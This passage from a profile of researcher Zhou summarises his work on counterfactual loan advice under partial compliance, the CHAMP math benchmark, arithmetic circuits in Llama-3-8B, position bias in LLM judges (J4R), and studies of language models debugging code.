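He also expects different methods to suit different uses. A developer hunting for a spurious correlation, a bank proving that it follows the rules and a rejected loan applicant who wants to be approved next time need different explanations. In the MIT News piece he listed debugging, scientific discovery, fairness auditing and "safety assurance" as uses that call for their own research. He says little in his thesis about how explanations would help with safety assurance. He cites a healthcare study by Yan Jia and others, which found explanations promising but not enough to establish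 that a model is safe. He also notes that some regulations require models' decisions to be explained. The watermark experiments suggest that a company could meet such a requirement with a wrong explanation.

Zhou's final standard for explanations is whether they help people in realistic studies, but he criticizes how researchers run these studies. They are expensive, and one he cites recruited 3,800 participants. The tasks range from spotting fake reviews to predicting house prices, so a result from one may not apply to another. In many studies, researchers ask participants whether they found the explanations useful or trusted the model more, although Gagan Bansal and others found that such ratings are poorly related to how well people perform.

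Even a study that measures people's performance can mislead. In a common design, people guess what the model will predict, with and without an explanation. The explanation is usually computed after the prediction, so it can reveal the answer. If a method coloured every word green whenever the model predicted "positive", participants could guess perfectly without learning anything about how the model reaches its predictions.

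## Research after the doctorate, at Amazon and Salesforce

### Following half the advice

Counterfactual explanations avoid one weakness of saliency maps, because a bank can check whether the suggested changes would lead to approval by running its model on the revised application. But many applicants will make only some of the changes. Zhou worked out what happens to these applicants in his paper on partial fulfilment, which he wrote alone and published after joining Amazon.

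An applicant may follow only part of the advice because they have enough savings to pay off only two of four credit cards, or because they misread a bulleted list of changes as a list of alternatives. If the bank refuses the new application, its program gives updated advice based on the applicant's changed circumstances, and the cycle repeats.

Zhou modelled this with an effort level u between 0 and 1. If an applicant's savings are x and the advice is to reach x′, the applicant gets to:

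(1 − u) × x + u × x′

At u = 0.5, an applicant with $20,000 who is advised to reach $40,000 gets to $30,000. For a category, such as the type of job, the applicant makes the change with probability u. Zhou then compared the total cost of all the changes with the cost of following the first piece of advice in full.

He proved that partial compliance never raises the total cost if the program always finds the cheapest route to approval. An applicant who moves towards the nearest acceptable application gets closer to it by at least as much as to any other, so it remains the nearest and the advice stays the same. The applicant may save money, because cautious advice often includes larger changes than the model requires.

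Finding the easiest route can take too much computation, so many programs use shortcuts that may miss it. Zhou gives an example in which the model would approve someone with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, or someone with $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. The program recommends the higher pair to an applicant with $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt. When the applicant is halfway there, at $30,000 and $3,000, the program recommends the lower pair instead. Halfway to that pair, the applicant is back at the start, and the cycle could repeat forever.

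Programs that search at random can also give suggestions that conflict with their earlier ones. In one simulation, Zhou placed five acceptable outcomes evenly around an applicant. Going halfway each time multiplied the total effort by ten, and going a tenth of the way multiplied it by more than 40,000. That layout is artificial, and the effects were much milder on real data. He tried 24 combinations of dataset, search method and rule for choosing among suggestions, using US census records from 1994 and 1,000 German credit records. On the census data, partial compliance raised the total effort by up to 80% in some combinations. On the German data, smaller steps reduced the total effort for two of the three search methods.

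Smaller steps also meant more applications. In most combinations, the number of applications rose faster for the groups that Zhou treated as potentially disadvantaged, such as women, but the total cost showed no consistent pattern.

These experiments used simulated applicants who made the same fraction of the recommended change each time. The paper therefore shows that inconsistent advice can harm applicants, but gives little idea of how often it harms real borrowers. Zhou suggests that banks could let people disclose their earlier applications so that the program can keep its advice consistent, which seems sensible however common the problem is.

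### Right answers by wrong steps

Zhou next studied large language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may contain mistakes even when the answer is right, though it looks like an explanation. CHAMP, the collection of competition problems, measured how often this happened. Yujun Mao was the first author and Zhou the last, a position that often goes to a project's senior researcher. A revised version that includes models from 2024 lists Zhou at Salesforce Research.

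The team adapted 270 problems from Arthur Engel's book *Problem-Solving Strategies*. They labelled each one with concepts, which are general facts such as x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), and hints, which are tricks for that problem, such as adding 1 to both sides. They also turned proofs into questions with answers that a program could check. For example, one exercise in the book is to prove that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime when n is greater than 1. In CHAMP, the question is how many values of n from 1 to 99 make the expression prime. The answer is one, which a model could guess after trying a few values.

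GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the ten models, gave the right final answer to 58.1% of the problems. Always guessing the most common answer of the relevant type would have scored 33.0%. Hints raised the scores of the four strongest models by about ten percentage points on average, but helped the others much less. An irrelevant concept could lower a model's score, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell to 51.9%.

The authors then read 540 solutions from four models and marked the first wrong step in each. In the GPT-4 Turbo sample, 56.7% of the final answers were right, but only 22.4% of the solutions were correct throughout. With concepts and hints, these figures rose to 68.7% and 44.8%.

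Models were also poor at finding such errors. When the team gave GPT-4 Turbo the book's 270 problems with correct solutions, the model reported a mistake in 161 of the solutions. Most of the weaker models did better, but only because they rarely reported mistakes. By contrast, GPT-4 was over 97% accurate at the easier task of comparing a final answer with the correct one.

The scores are outdated because current models solve far harder problems, but researchers still use the annotations. For example, *Not All Gap Correction Helps* (2026) includes CHAMP in its tests of how models use extra information.

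### Where a model does mental arithmetic

When a model answers immediately, there is no written reasoning to help explain the answer. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied how models do sums such as 42 + 20 − 15 without writing any working. Siddarth Mamidanna, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, was the first author, and Zhou was again the last.

The paper lists Zhou at Datadog AI Research. Shamieh writes in *Datadog AI Research Lab Spotlight* that the lab builds AI models and agents for observability, the monitoring of software systems. Zhou had probably left Salesforce by September 2025, in which case Salesforce's undated profile of him is out of date. His later papers with Salesforce colleagues may come from work he did at the company, as J4R does.

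A language model splits its input into tokens, which here are numbers, symbols and spaces, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second operation processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from its internal state at the last position. In principle, it could add 42 and 20 at the position of the 20 and subtract 15 further along, or do the whole calculation at the last position.

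To find out how much of this machinery the model needs, the team put three restrictions on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31:

1. In layers 0 to 14, no position receives information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the sum.
2. From layer 15 onwards, only the last position can receive information from the others.
3. Even the last position can receive it only in layers 15 and 16. The remaining layers must finish the calculation there, without looking back.

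The first restriction requires some care. When the researchers simply cut the connections between tokens in the early layers, the model got every sum wrong, probably because the later layers received internal states unlike any from training. They therefore developed context-aware mean ablation (CAMA), which replaces the state at each position with an average:

new state at position t = average of m(x′, t, L), over prompts x′ with the same token at position t

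Here m(x′, t, L) is the state at position t after L layers, and L is 15 for Llama-3-8B. For the 20 in 42 + 20 − 15, the team ran many sums of the same form, with 20 in the same place and different first numbers, and averaged the resulting states. The average keeps the information that 20 is the second number in a sum but removes information about the 42.

For the other two restrictions, they used attention-based peeking (ABP). Attention gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights. ABP sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The researchers never blocked attention to the marker at the start of the text, because the model did very badly without it.

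The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model got right. It did equally well on A − B − C and scored 94.4% on A + B − C. It scored only 31.2% on A − B + C, but the full model solved fewer than 30% of those problems. These results are good evidence that the restricted circuit is sufficient for this kind of arithmetic. In particular, the model does not need to compute A + B at an earlier position before dealing with C.

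The team tested whether the circuit is necessary by blocking the last position in the full model from receiving information from the numbers, one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 sharply reduced performance on every task, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two. The two layers contain 64 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers could remove 59 of them from the restricted model and keep 95.5% accuracy on A + B + C. Three of the remaining five heads each focused on a different number. The same heads mattered most in the full model, which suggests that the restrictions had not forced the model to use an entirely new method.

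The evidence for necessity is narrower than the evidence for sufficiency. It shows that the full model relies on these two layers to bring the numbers together, but it doesn't rule out that the model normally does useful work elsewhere too. Blocking layer 13 also damaged the full model's performance on A − B − C, although the restricted model solved those problems without transferring numbers in that layer. The full model may therefore use routes that aren't needed to solve them.

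The circuit also handles a narrower range of problems than "mental math" might suggest. It worked perfectly on "The sum of A and B is", but failed when the team put the same addition into a short story about John's and Jane's cookies. The full model solved 99.8% of the story problems, and the restricted model solved only 0.5% of those. It also failed on short Python programs. Evidently the model needs other connections to work out which calculation a story or program calls for.

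Two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, kept between 44% and 79% of their correct answers under similar restrictions, even when given seven or eight layers to transfer information. The method also requires each number to be a single token, so it doesn't work on models such as Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into digits.

Zhou and his coauthors suspect that training explains the pattern. A model is trained to predict the next token at every position, so training may do little to encourage intermediate work at one position that helps at a later one. They did not test this idea.

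### Judges that change their minds

Most of Zhou's evaluation research with Salesforce colleagues concerns LLM judges, language models that grade or compare other models' answers. Companies use them because human graders are slow and expensive. Zhou led a 2025 benchmark of these judges called JETTS. His later co-authors cite it for the finding that judges have trouble assessing a single answer to a reasoning problem. He also joined two projects to train better judges.

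The earlier project, *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), trained judges of three sizes on 680,000 examples. The training method uses pairs of outputs and makes the model more likely to produce the better one in each pair. The judges learned from these pairs to write useful critiques as well as reach the right verdict. Even the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at choosing between two answers.

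*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, addressed a more specific fault called position bias, in which a judge may change its verdict when the two answers it is comparing swap places. The bias was worst on hard reasoning problems. CompassJudger-7B, the judge the team started from, chose the same answer in both orders on only 68.9% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a test made up of such problems.

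The usual remedy is to include both orders in the training data, but training then treats them as unrelated examples even though they are the same question. The J4R team linked them by modifying Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model answers the same question many times, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely.

Suppose a pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer. The judge produces 16 verdicts with the correct answer first and 16 with it second. Each verdict earns a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (There is also a small reward for correct formatting, which this example leaves out.) The new method then calculates a training score for each verdict:

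score = (R − mean of all 32) / spread of all 32 + (R − mean of its 16) / spread of its 16

The spread is the standard deviation. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, the scores might look like this:

| Position of the correct answer | Right verdicts | Score for a right verdict | Score for a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 16 | 1.58 | −2.73 |
| Second | 4 of 16 | 2.73 | −1.58 |

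A verdict becomes more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. A judge gets the largest reward for picking the correct answer when that answer is in the position it usually picks less often. The first half of the formula compares verdicts across both orders, and the second half compares them within one order.

Both halves of the formula mattered. The team counted a judge as right on a pair only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. CompassJudger-7B began at 49.1% on JudgeBench. Training with only the first half of the formula left it there, and ordinary GRPO with both orders in the data raised it to between 51% and 52%. The full method raised it to 56.9%, and the judge chose the same answer in both orders 81.1% of the time. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the full method's lead over the best ordinary GRPO result is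 17 pairs. The full method also came first on ReasoningJudgeBench, a new set of 1,483 pairs that the team built, so its lead on JudgeBench is less likely to be a fluke.

Other training methods did worse with the same data. Preference training, the general approach used in the 680,000-example project, lowered the starting judge's score on JudgeBench to 46.6%. Teaching the starting judge to imitate a larger model's verdicts lowered its score to 42.9%. Specialising in reasoning also made J4R worse at judging whether chat answers were helpful and harmless.

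The paper highlights J4R's 6.7% gain over GPT-4o, a relative improvement from an average of 47.2% to 50.4% across three benchmarks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was an old comparison by the time the paper appeared at ACL. OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, averaged 76.6% in the same tests. J4R's main attraction is its small size. With 7 billion parameters, it needs little enough computing power to run many times on the same pair and take a majority vote. When the team gave it as much computing power as a judge with 32 billion parameters, it scored 64.9% on JudgeBench against the larger judge's 54.3%.

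### Agents and debugging

Since then, Zhou has contributed to several papers on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. He worked with Tenghao Huang and colleagues (2026) on generating practice tasks for agents that browse the web. In *MMPersuade*, Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents were better at persuading one another when they could use images as well as text.

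He was also third author of a study of debugging for the EMNLP conference in 2026, in which Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on programs that other models had written. These programs passed most of their tests but failed in unusual cases. The models had to show that each program was faulty by finding an input that made the program give the wrong output. On average, 87.7% of their proposed inputs were valid, but only 68.3% exposed the fault. Requiring the correct output as well lowered the success rate by only another 2.7 percentage points, so the main difficulty was guessing where the program might go wrong.

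Models repaired 66.8% of the programs when they had a test that exposed the fault, and 25.2% when the test did not expose it. Some of this gap may arise because obvious bugs are easier both to expose and to fix. Asking a model to write its own test during a repair lowered its success rate by 5.6 points compared with only telling it that the program had a bug. *VIBEPASS* (2026), which appears to be an earlier version of the study, used 173 faulty programs and found self-written tests at least as useful as tests from elsewhere. The later version separates tests that a model writes during the repair from those it writes beforehand, and finds that the tests written beforehand made little difference on average.
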